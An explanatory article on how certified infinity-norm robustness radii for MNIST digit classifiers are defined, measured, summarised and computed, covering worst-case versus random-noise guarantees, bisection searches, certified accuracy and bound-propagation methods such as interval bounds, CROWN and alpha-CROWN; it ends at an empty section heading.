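# Certified infinity-norm radii for MNIST classifiers: how they are measured and when they can be compared

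## What does it mean to certify a region around a digit image?

A certified radius is a guarantee about a classifier's answers near one image. If a neural network correctly classifies a picture of a handwritten 7 with a certified radius of 0.05, its answer stays 7 even if every pixel gets lighter or darker by up to 5% of the range from black to white, in any combination. A weaker guarantee covers random changes of the same maximum size and allows a small chance of a wrong answer. Published radii vary widely, even between methods that offer the same kind of guarantee. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, reported a region with a radius "nearly 50 times larger" than the leading earlier method for random noise could certify.

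### The digits and the classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a set of small grey images that has been a standard test for classifiers for decades. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) traces it to the late 1980s, when the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data to compare them. NIST collected handwriting from Census employees and from 500 high school students, whose digits proved much harder to classify. Yann LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two groups equally, made sure no writer appeared in both the training and test sets, and shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28. This "modified NIST" has 60,000 training images and 10,000 public test images in ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. Yadav and Bottou later rebuilt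 another 50,000 lost test images (*Cold Case*, 2019), but the 10,000 remain the standard test set.

Classifying MNIST digits is a nearly solved problem, and the best accuracy that Wagstaff cites is 99.87%. Certifying a region around an image is much harder, because the region contains infinitely many other images and the strict guarantee fails if the classifier gets even one of them wrong. For the common type of network described below, deciding exactly whether the region contains a misclassified image is NP-complete, as Li, Xie and Li explain in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods. The running time of every known exact method can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network. MNIST is still used for certification because small images and small networks keep the problem manageable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural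 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use an MNIST classifier, one image, a radius and a time limit as their example of a typical problem.

An image enters the network as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white of the stroke. In a feed-forward network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), these numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs z by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and replaces every negative result with zero:

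z_next = max(0, Wz + b)

The last layer skips the replacement and produces ten class scores, f₀(x) to f₉(x). The classifier's answer is the digit with the highest score. Anderson and Sojoudi tested ReLU networks from 2 × [20], which has two hidden layers of 20 units each, up to 4 × [1024]. They also tested networks with smoother functions, such as tanh, instead of ReLU.

Certification works with differences between scores. If c is the correct digit and i is a rival, the margin against i is

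g_i(x) = f_c(x) − f_i(x).

If a network gives an image of a 7 a score of 9.1 for 7 and 6.4 for 1, the image has a margin of 2.7 against 1. Every image has nine such margins, and the network classifies it correctly when all nine are positive. Some researchers, including Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *PROVEN*, measure margins from the digit the network predicts for the original image instead of from the correct digit. The choice makes no difference if the network classifies the original correctly. If it doesn't, a radius measured from the predicted digit certifies that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.

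### The cube around an image

Let x̄ be the original image. The region B(x̄, r) contains every image x with

|x_j − x̄_j| ≤ r for each pixel j = 1, …, 784.

The infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, so B(x̄, r) is the infinity-norm ball of radius r. This ball is a cube in 784 dimensions with sides of length 2r.

On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to about 25 levels. The background can change from black to a very dark grey while the stroke becomes a slightly duller white, which leaves four fifths of the contrast. Alternatively, some pixels can get lighter and others darker in a speckled pattern. A person would still read the digit in either case. But these small changes add up. If all 784 pixels change by the full 0.1, the straight-line distance from the original image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or 28 times the radius.

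At a radius of 0.5, every pixel can reach the middle value 0.5, so the cube around any digit image contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so if it classifies a 3 and an 8 correctly, it cannot keep those labels throughout both cubes.

The cube is a convenient but crude definition of "similar image". Moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, which puts the image far outside a cube of radius 0.1, although a reader would hardly notice the shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness because a radius has no meaning without a stated norm, and no norm it discusses matches human perception perfectly.

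In the full cube, a background pixel at 0 can move down to −0.1, a value that no real image contains. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) keeps only the part of the cube where every pixel lies between 0 and 1, while Anderson and Sojoudi use the full cube. A strict guarantee over the full cube also holds over the trimmed one, but a guarantee for random noise may not, because the noise has a different distribution on each.

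### Two guarantees for one cube

A worst-case certificate is a proof that

g_i(x) > 0 for every x in B(x̄, r) and every rival i.

Li and colleagues treat this as a minimization problem, which means finding the smallest margin against each rival anywhere in the cube and checking that it is above zero. Proving a positive lower bound on each minimum is enough to certify the region, even if the exact minimum is never found.

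A random-noise certificate concerns an image X that comes at random from a stated distribution over the same cube. It guarantees that

P(g_i(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the permitted failure probability. Anderson and Sojoudi state this for one rival at a time and count a tie as correct. If the bound holds separately for all nine rivals, the chance that any of them wins is at most 9p.

When the distribution is uniform, the probability of failure is the share of the cube's volume that the network misclassifies. A certificate with p = 0.001 allows errors in a thousandth of the cube, and these may lie anywhere in it, including close to the original image. Anderson and Sojoudi computed radii for values of p as high as 0.5, at which the network may predict the rival class in half the cube.

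Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, equate a failure probability of zero with the worst-case guarantee. For the networks considered here this is right, apart from ties. The margin changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is negative at one point of the cube, it is negative throughout a small neighbourhood, which has positive volume. The worst-case certificate is thus the limiting case p = 0, and it implies the random-noise certificate for every distribution over the cube. For the same network and image, the largest radius that satisfies the random-noise guarantee is therefore at least as large as the largest that satisfies the worst-case one, and often many times larger.

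Any certificate based on random samples can be false because of an unlucky draw, and the certificate error β is the probability that this happens. For example, if a network misclassifies exactly a thousandth of the cube, an evaluator who tests 1,000 random images from it has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of seeing no error. This error is separate from the permitted failure probability p, which concerns noise in the classifier's inputs during use. Anderson and Sojoudi set β to 0.00001 in their MNIST experiments.

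The word "probabilistic" can mean that either p or β is above zero. Weng and colleagues call their certificates probabilistic because p is above zero. They calculate the bound from the network's weights, draw no samples and have no β. Li and colleagues use "probabilistic verification" for methods that make a worst-case claim, with p equal to zero, but have a small probability β, such as 0.1%, of making that claim wrongly.

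### Why a failed attack proves little

Attacking a classifier is a quick way to test it. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls them back whenever they leave the cube. If the attack finds a misclassified image, that image refutes any worst-case certificate at that radius. If it finds none, the cube may still contain one that the search missed.

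Tjeng and colleagues measured how often an attack fails to find a misclassified image that exists. They built a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves a cube safe or finds a misclassified image in it. On a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, the attack succeeded on 4.11% of the test images at that radius. The exact figure was 4.38%, so the attack had missed 27 images out of 10,000. On a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, the attack succeeded on 39.22% at that radius and the exact figure was 48.98%. An evaluator who trusted the attack would have counted 976 vulnerable images as safe. These gaps are mild because the attack was strong. Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that withstood the attacks of their day but failed against new ones.

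Failure to certify a region also doesn't prove that it contains an adversarial example. For the first of those networks, an earlier certification method could prove only that the error was at most 5.82%. That bound included 144 images (1.44 percentage points) that were safe but that the method was too coarse to certify.

### An adversary or a noisy sensor

The worst-case guarantee is suitable when someone chooses the change to the image. An attacker will look for a point in the thousandth of the cube that the random-noise certificate does not cover, rather than a typical point. Someone might have a motive to do this in check reading, one of the original uses for NIST's digits.

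The strict guarantee may be too demanding for accidental disturbances. Webb and colleagues argue that a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car almost certainly can't be trained to be perfectly robust. The manufacturer must still decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and can do so by comparing the network's failure probability with an acceptable level of risk. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, similarly associates worst-case analysis with security and failure probabilities with reliability in benign surroundings.

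This argument is persuasive only as far as the stated distribution resembles the real disturbance. Weng and colleagues name data quantization, preprocessing and background noise as sources of random change. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, offer uniform noise in the infinity-norm ball as a model of quantization, the rounding of pixels to a limited set of grey levels. Rounding to six evenly spaced levels moves a pixel by at most 0.1, which matches a ball of radius 0.1. But such rounding leaves pure black and pure white pixels unchanged, and an MNIST image has many of them, whereas uniform noise disturbs every pixel independently. A shadow across the page or a smear on the scanner glass also differs from uniform noise, because it shifts neighbouring pixels together. A certificate for uniform noise does not cover rounding, shadows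 or smears, but a worst-case certificate does as long as no pixel moves by more than r.

### Three meanings of "uniform", and the letters

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, call a bound uniform when it is the same for every pixel. With only two pixels, a uniform region under the infinity norm is a square and a non-uniform one is a rectangle. Franceschi and colleagues instead use "uniform" for random noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball. Under the infinity norm the ball is a cube, so each pixel changes independently by an amount between −r and r, with all amounts equally likely. Both meanings apply to the "uniform infinity-norm uncertainty region" that Anderson and Sojoudi use for their MNIST networks, because the limit is the same for all pixels and the noise in the experiments has a uniform distribution.

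Uniform noise can also be part of the classifier. To make its predictions steadier, a smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the results. As Zhao points out, the resulting certificate is usually a worst-case one. It applies only to the averaged prediction and doesn't guarantee anything about the network on its own.

The papers' notation is as confusing as their terminology, but three letters are enough to translate between them: r for the radius, p for the permitted failure probability and β for the certificate error. Tjeng and colleagues use ε for r, so an ε of 0.25 would mean a change of a quarter of the grey scale, while Anderson and Sojoudi use ε for p, so the same value would mean a permitted failure rate of one in four. Zhao and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) both use γ for the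 radius. Weng and colleagues describe a guarantee with p = 0.0001 as having "99.99% confidence", which a statistician could easily take for a statement about β. The sign of the margin also varies. Webb and colleagues subtract the correct class's score from the rival's, so a margin of zero or more means failure, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) follows them.

| Source | Radius r | Failure probability p | Certificate error β | Possible confusion |
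|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | ε | none | none | |
| Li and colleagues | ε | none | α | α is a probability |
| Weng and colleagues | ε | 1 − γ_L | none | "confidence" refers to p |
| Webb and colleagues | ε | 𝓘 | none | margin has the opposite sign |
| Franceschi and colleagues | r | ε | none | p identifies the norm |
| Zhao | γ | 1 − PR | none | PR is the probability of an unchanged answer |
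| Anderson and Sojoudi | α | ε | δ | r is a bound on the margin; δ is also the noise |

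## How is a certified radius measured and reported?

Most certification methods take an image and a radius and either certify the image at that radius or fail to, so finding the largest radius a method can certify requires a search. Papers then summarize the results for ten, a hundred or ten thousand images as one number. Choices in the search and the summary can change that number even if the network stays the same.

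### Bisection for one image

A worst-case certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius, because the smaller cube lies inside the larger one. Bisection relies on this to narrow the range between a radius that passed and one that failed. Each step tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if it passes and the new upper end if it fails. The search stops when the range is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

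Suppose an image has a true radius of 0.042 and a complete verifier runs the tests. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.4 and has a tolerance of 0.001.

| Test | Radius | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | refuted | 0 to 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | refuted | 0 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | refuted | 0 to 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.025 | proved | 0.025 to 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0375 | proved | 0.0375 to 0.05 |
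| 6 | 0.0438 | refuted | 0.0375 to 0.0438 |
| 7 | 0.0406 | proved | 0.0406 to 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.0422 | refuted | 0.0406 to 0.0422 |
| 9 | 0.0414 | proved | 0.0414 to 0.0422 |

The certified radius is 0.0414, the largest radius with a proof. Each further test halves the interval, so making the result ten times more precise takes only three or four more tests.

The same search works with a method that sometimes fails to certify a safe cube, but the upper end is then only the smallest radius at which the method failed, and the true radius may be well above it. Weng and colleagues use bisection with such methods for worst-case radii and for their random-noise radii.

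Bisection is less dependable for random noise, because the guarantee can fail at one radius and hold at a larger one. Suppose the only misclassified images near a digit fill one small region. When the cube first grows to include that region, the region may take up more than the permitted share p of the cube's volume. As the cube grows further, that share can fall below p again. The radius that bisection returns would then depend on which radii it tested.

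### When the verifier runs out of time

The slowest tests are usually those close to the true radius, because a proof is easy far below it and a misclassified image is easy to find far above it. Bisection converges on the true radius, so a complete verifier often reaches its time limit in the last few steps.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran such searches on 12 MNIST networks that verification researchers often use, all fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. They searched a grid of 200 radii (0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.399) and allowed one hour of processor time per test.

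Testing two radii at once cut the average wait on the training images from 2.7 hours per image to 1.9. If the larger radius proves safe, the smaller one must be safe too, so the program can cancel the test of the smaller radius. If the smaller radius is refuted, so is the larger, and the program can cancel the test of the larger radius. The searches for all 12 networks still took 8,132 hours of processor time, which helps explain why exact studies use so few images.

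In 61 of the 2,301 searches, time-outs or memory failures left unresolved grid points between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one. In the rest, the two radii were adjacent grid points, 0.002 apart. Bosman and colleagues always report the proved radius, which is the safe choice, but a shorter time limit can therefore give the same network a smaller radius.

The gaps were much wider for networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training). For one convolutional network trained against attacks of radius 0.1, failed tests widened the gap for 99% of the test images. The proved radii averaged 0.133 and the refuted radii were on average 0.053 higher, so the mean true radius could be anywhere from 0.133 to about 0.186, which is about 40% higher.

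A search can also respond to a time-out by testing a radius that is easier to decide. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that first tries the midpoint of the interval. If that test times out, the search tries a point a quarter of the way up, then three quarters, then points still closer to the ends. When the verifier finds a misclassified image, the search lowers the upper end of the interval to that image's distance from the original, which may be smaller than the radius under test.

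The main contribution of Elsaleh and colleagues is to reuse work between radii. Many complete verifiers go through the ReLUs one at a time and fix whether each outputs zero. When a combination of these choices allows no misclassified image, the verifier discards it. They call such a combination a conflict. Verifiers normally delete their conflicts before the next test, but a conflict in a large cube is also a conflict in any smaller cube inside it. The reverse is not always true, so each test reuses conflicts only from earlier tests at larger radii.

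Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and ran it on 1,000 MNIST test images with a tolerance of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. More than 800 images remained unsolved, even though they used a small network from the 2021 verification competition. The average radius of the 185 solved images could be misleading, because images that a verifier finishes quickly may have unusual radii.

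### Mean radius or certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a set of images in one of two ways. The mean radius is the average of the certified radii r₁, …, r_n. Certified accuracy fixes a radius r in advance and counts the images that pass:

certified accuracy at r = (number of correctly classified images with r_i ≥ r) / n.

Certified accuracy takes less computation, because each image needs one test instead of about a dozen. It also makes time-outs simple to handle. Li and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per image in their benchmark and counted an unfinished test as "not verified".

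The two measures can rank networks differently. Here are invented radii for five images on two networks:

| | Radii of the five images | Mean radius | Certified accuracy at 0.1 | Certified accuracy at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.12 | 100% | 0% |
| Network B | 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% | 60% |

Network B has the larger mean radius, but A has the higher certified accuracy at 0.1 because two of B's images have certified radii below 0.1. At 0.15, B has the higher certified accuracy. On a graph of certified accuracy against r, the mean radius is the total area under the curve if misclassified images count as having radius zero, while certified accuracy at a given radius is the curve's height at that point.

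Bosman and colleagues found such a reversal between two real networks, "net" and "relu_4_1024". At a radius of 0.012, all the correctly classified training images were safe on "net" and 93% were safe on "relu_4_1024". At 0.04, 49% were safe on "net" and 66% on "relu_4_1024". "relu_4_1024" also has the larger mean radius (0.073, compared with 0.042), but "net" is still the better choice for someone who expects only very small disturbances.

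The appropriate radii depend on how the networks were trained. On MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 are the usual choices for networks trained to be certifiable. In a ranking by Li and colleagues that runs to February 2022, the best certified accuracies were 97.95% at 0.1 and 93.20% at 0.3. Each figure depends on both the network and the verification method, since most of these networks were trained to suit a particular method. The 12 ordinary networks had mean radii between 0.027 and 0.068 on test images, so at 0.3 they would all have a certified accuracy of about zero and could not be usefully compared.

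### The distribution behind the average

Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a radius. Bosman and colleagues call the spread of true radii over a set of images a critical-ε distribution. For 11 of their 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, an image is as likely to have more than twice the median radius as less than half of it, and a few very large radii pull the mean above the median.

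If the log-normal shape held generally, a researcher could measure a hundred images and estimate certified accuracy at any radius, but the evidence for it is limited. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. With at most 100 images per network, the test can miss moderate departures from the fitted shape. When they took 400 training images for each of five networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They attribute this to how the test behaves with large samples and with radii restricted to a grid, but the shape may also be only approximately right. Most of the adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST networks failed the test even with about 100 images.

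The same test found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. The means were higher on training images for ten networks and equal for the other two. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because all the networks were evaluated on the same images, and the first 100 test images may be harder.

### Units, clipping and rival classes

A radius has the same units as the pixels, so a radius of 0.1 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 if they are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Normalisation also rescales the radius, but is easier to overlook. Programmers often subtract the mean of the training pixels (0.1307) from every MNIST pixel and divide by their standard deviation (0.3081). Only the division changes the radius. A radius of 0.1 measured after this step is 0.031 on the original scale, so the radii in two papers that both report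 "0.1" may differ by a factor of about three.

Clipping the cube to valid pixel values can increase a worst-case radius but never reduce it. Suppose a linear classifier is given an image in which 80% of the pixels are pure black and the rest are grey. All weights have the same size, with as many positive as negative in each group. An attacker can use every pixel in the full cube, but after clipping, black pixels can only get lighter, which hurts the margin for just half of them. The attacker keeps 60% of the original effect, so the radius grows by two thirds. A real network will give a different figure, but the example shows that clipping can change the radius more than many improvements in method. Weng and colleagues let the noise on each pixel range over the full interval of width 2r, without clipping.

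The choice of rival class can have a similar effect. A worst-case certificate must cover all nine rivals, so an image's certified radius is the smallest of nine. Some experiments instead pick one rival at random for each image. Suppose an image of a 4 has a radius of 0.03 against 9, which it resembles, and 0.06 against each of the other eight digits. Its certified radius is 0.03, but its average radius over randomly chosen rivals is 0.057. A mean over random rivals is useful for comparing two methods tested against the same rivals, but it doesn't measure how far the pixels can move before the predicted digit may change.

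### Misclassified images

Li and colleagues include misclassified images in the denominator of certified accuracy and count them as failures, while Bosman and colleagues exclude them. If the misclassified images are included, the figure for "net" at 0.04 stays at about 49%, and the figure for "relu_4_1024" falls from 66% to about 61%.

Counting misclassified images as zero, instead of leaving them out of the mean, can change which network ranks first. On the training images, "relu_4_1024" has the highest mean radius of the 12 networks, 0.073, followed by "net_256x4" at 0.072. But "relu_4_1024" misclassified seven of the 100 images and "net_256x4" only two. If those images count as zero, the means fall to 0.068 and 0.071, which puts "net_256x4" ahead. The effect is largest for inaccurate networks. The least accurate of the 12, "nn", classified only 76 of the 100 test images correctly, and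 its mean falls from 0.027 to 0.021.

A third option is to measure the radius within which the network keeps its wrong answer for a misclassified image. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports average radii for correctly classified and misclassified images on eight small MNIST networks. On one network, the averages were 0.0227 for correctly classified images and 0.0056 for misclassified ones. Across the eight, the average was about two to four times as large for correctly classified images as for misclassified ones. Including misclassified images would barely change the overall mean for these networks, because they misclassify fewer than 5% of images, but it would count stable mistakes as robustness.

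### How many images are enough?

Many published means come from very few images. Weng and colleagues averaged over 10 images per network in their main results, then checked how much the choice of images mattered. For a ReLU network labelled 3 × [1024], they computed the mean worst-case radius for each of 100 random samples of 10 test images. They did the same with samples of 50 and 100 images.

| Images per average | Mean of the 100 averages | Standard deviation |
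|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02559 | 0.00165 |
| 50 | 0.02581 | 0.00076 |
| 100 | 0.02579 | 0.00054 |

The standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, as expected. With 10 images, about one average in 20 will be off by more than 13%. The single 10-image sample in the main results gave 0.02397, about 6% below the average of the repeated trials. A difference of a few per cent between two papers that each used their own 10 images could therefore be due to the choice of images alone.

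These errors come only from the choice of images for one fixed network. Retraining the same design from a different random start adds further variation. The spread also depends on the kind of radius. Weng and colleagues' figures imply that individual certified radii vary by about a fifth of their mean. The true radii that Bosman and colleagues measured on one network, "relu_9_200", had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, more than half the mean. An average over 100 such images has a standard error of about 5%, and reducing it to 2% would take roughly 700 images.

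The ratio between two methods' radii varies much less if both methods use the same images. In the 10-image trials, the random-noise radius of Weng and colleagues exceeded the worst-case radius by 44.75% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. If the two averages had come from separate sets of 10 images, the standard deviation would have been about 13 percentage points. Using the same images cancels most of the sampling error because an image with an unusually large radius under one method tends to have a large radius under the other.

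## How do worst-case methods compute a radius from the network's weights?

Fast worst-case methods test a cube by using the network's weights to compute a lower bound on the margin against each rival class. A tighter bound, one closer to the true minimum margin, stays positive in larger cubes, so it certifies a larger radius for the same network and image.

### A network with two pixels

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a network with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one rival class. Its margin is

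g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The original image is (0, 0), where the margin is 2, and pixels may be negative to keep the numbers simple. The two hidden units come from a worked example by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced a method called DeepPoly.

This network is small enough to solve exactly. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs of the two units. When both are positive, x₂ cancels and the ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2r. When only one is positive, the total equals that input, which is also at most 2r. The smallest margin in the cube is therefore 2 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 1, so the true radius is 1.

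### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each layer's intervals as a list of midpoints m and a list of half-widths h. At the input, the midpoints are the pixels of the original image and every half-width is r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

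m_next = Wm + b and h_next = |W|h,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't affect the half-width because every input can move in either direction. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, each pixel ranges from −r to r, so z₁ and z₂ each range from −2r to 2r. After the ReLUs, each unit ranges from 0 to 2r. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 2 − 2r − 2r = 2 − 4r, which reaches zero at r = 0.5. Interval bound propagation therefore certifies half the true radius.

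Each of these intervals is exact, and the loss comes from combining them. The first unit reaches 2r only when x₂ = r, and the second only when x₂ = −r, so no image makes both units that large at once. The calculation still uses that pair of values because the intervals don't reflect that the units share a pixel.

Bounding the two class scores separately would cause a similar loss. Suppose the correct class's score is 2 + ReLU(z₁) and the rival's is 2ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), which gives the same margin g. The correct score is at least 2 and the rival's is at most 6r, so separate bounds guarantee a margin of only 2 − 6r, which gives a radius of 1/3. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix before bounding the difference. The more precise methods below need the same step. On the full network that Singh and colleagues analyse, separate bounds allow the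 score difference to be as low as −1, while bounding the difference directly proves that it is at least 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation tracks how the units depend on the pixels. It finds a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin in the cube, then computes that function's minimum there. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, Fast-Lin. PROVEN later reused linear functions of this kind for random noise.

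The method first sorts the hidden units by the interval from l to u that contains each unit's input z. If l is zero or more, the ReLU always passes its input on unchanged. If u is zero or less, the ReLU always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is already linear throughout the cube. The remaining units, with l below zero and u above it, are undecided (many papers call them "unstable"). The method encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

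s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin.

The method then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces every output that has a positive weight with its lower line and every output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, and these are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The method repeats the replacement until only pixels remain:

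g(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + c.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares this to backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients during training. The two take a similar amount of time.

Finding the minimum of a linear function over a cube needs no search. Each pixel moves by r in whichever direction lowers the function, which lowers it by r times the size of that pixel's coefficient. The minimum is

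a·x̄ + c − r‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ = |a₁| + … + |a₇₈₄|.

In words, it is the function's value at the original image minus r times the 1-norm of its coefficients.

In the example, both units are undecided, with l = −2r and u = 2r, so the chord is z/2 + r. Both units have a negative weight in the margin and need only their chords:

g(x) ≥ 2 − (z₁/2 + r) − (z₂/2 + r) = 2 − 2r − x₁.

This time x₂ cancels, as it does in the exact solution. The coefficients are −1 and 0, so the minimum is 2 − 2r − r = 2 − 3r, and the certified radius is 2/3.

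| Method | Lower bound on g | Bound at r = 0.6 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 − 4r | −0.4 | 1/2 |
| Linear bounds | 2 − 3r | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| Exact minimum | 2 − 2r | 0.8 | 1 |

Singh and colleagues point out that the substitution can stop at any layer and use that layer's intervals, which is faster but less precise. In the example, stopping at the outputs of the hidden units gives the interval result again.

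Drawing the chords requires an interval for every hidden unit's input. The method finds these intervals with the same procedure, treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the output. It starts with the first layer, where the intervals are exact because no ReLU comes before them. It uses them to draw the lines for bounding the second layer, then continues in the same way through the later layers. Most of the computation goes into this repetition. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the running time of their method, CROWN, grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. They could still process an image on a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

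On a real network, a and c also depend on r, so one can't find the radius by setting the minimum to zero and solving for r. Suppose that at a radius of 0.04 the linear function has a value of 1.5 at the original image and its coefficients have a 1-norm of 30. Its minimum is 1.5 − 0.04 × 30 = 0.3, which certifies the image at 0.04. The same formula would reach zero at 0.05, but the function is a valid lower bound only inside the cube of radius 0.04. In a larger cube the intervals are wider and the chords higher, so the method has to compute a new function. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore find the radius by bisection.

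### Choosing the lower line

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l). Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds on the output have the same coefficients, and one series of matrix multiplications produces both. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from linear programming theory.

CROWN lets the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's. The lower slope is 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is u|l|/2 for Fast-Lin and min(u, |l|)²/2 for CROWN. For an input between −1 and 3, it falls from 1.5 to 0.5. In the first layer, each interval is centred on the unit's input at the original image, so CROWN's lower line has the same slope as the ReLU at that input.

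On an MNIST network labelled 4 × [1024], the change raised the mean certified radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997, and the average time per image from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the same 100 images with the same randomly chosen rival classes, so the choice of images cannot explain the gain.

DeepPoly follows the same area rule, except that it chooses a slope of 0 when u and |l| are equal. Even this small difference can matter. Changing one sign in the example gives

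g′(x) = 2 + ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

Its smallest margin is again 2 − 2r, now at the corner (r, −r), and its true radius is again 1. The first unit now has a positive weight, so the bound uses its lower line s·z₁:

g′(x) ≥ 2 − r + (s − ½)x₁ + (s + ½)x₂.

For any slope s up to ½, the 1-norm of the coefficients is 1 and the minimum is 2 − 2r, which is exact. For s = 1, the 1-norm is 2 and the minimum is only 2 − 3r. All slopes give the same area here because u and |l| are equal. CROWN's rule sets s = 1 and certifies a radius of 2/3, while DeepPoly's sets s = 0 and certifies 1. Fast-Lin, which uses s = ½, and interval bound propagation also certify 1. CROWN usually certifies a larger radius than these two older methods, but area is only a rough guide to which slope gives the best final bound.

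*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the rule with a search, now known as α-CROWN. The lower line of each undecided unit has its own slope α, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The search computes how a slight change in each slope would affect the final bound, then moves all the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. It resets any slope that falls below 0 to 0 and any that rises above 1 to 1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that starts from CROWN's slopes and takes a fixed number of steps. In the modified example, the search would start at a slope of 1 and lower it to ½, where the bound is exact. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the certificate is valid whenever the search stops.

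This improvement takes more time because each α-CROWN search step adds another full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no search steps.

A linear program keeps the chord and two lower lines, 0 and z, for every undecided unit, and a solver finds the lowest margin that satisfies all these constraints. Backward substitution can't keep both lower lines, as Singh and colleagues explain, because a sum of p such units would have 2^p different lower bounds. α-CROWN instead searches for the best single lower line for each undecided unit. If the intervals of the hidden units are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues found that their search could be 10 to 100 times faster than a linear programming solver.

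α-CROWN can even give a tighter bound than the linear program. The slopes in early layers affect the intervals in later layers, so the search can narrow those intervals while it improves the final bound. The linear program has to take them as given, because making them variables would stop the problem being linear. The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) shows that the verifier α,β-CROWN still relies on these optimised linear bounds.

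### What the chords lose

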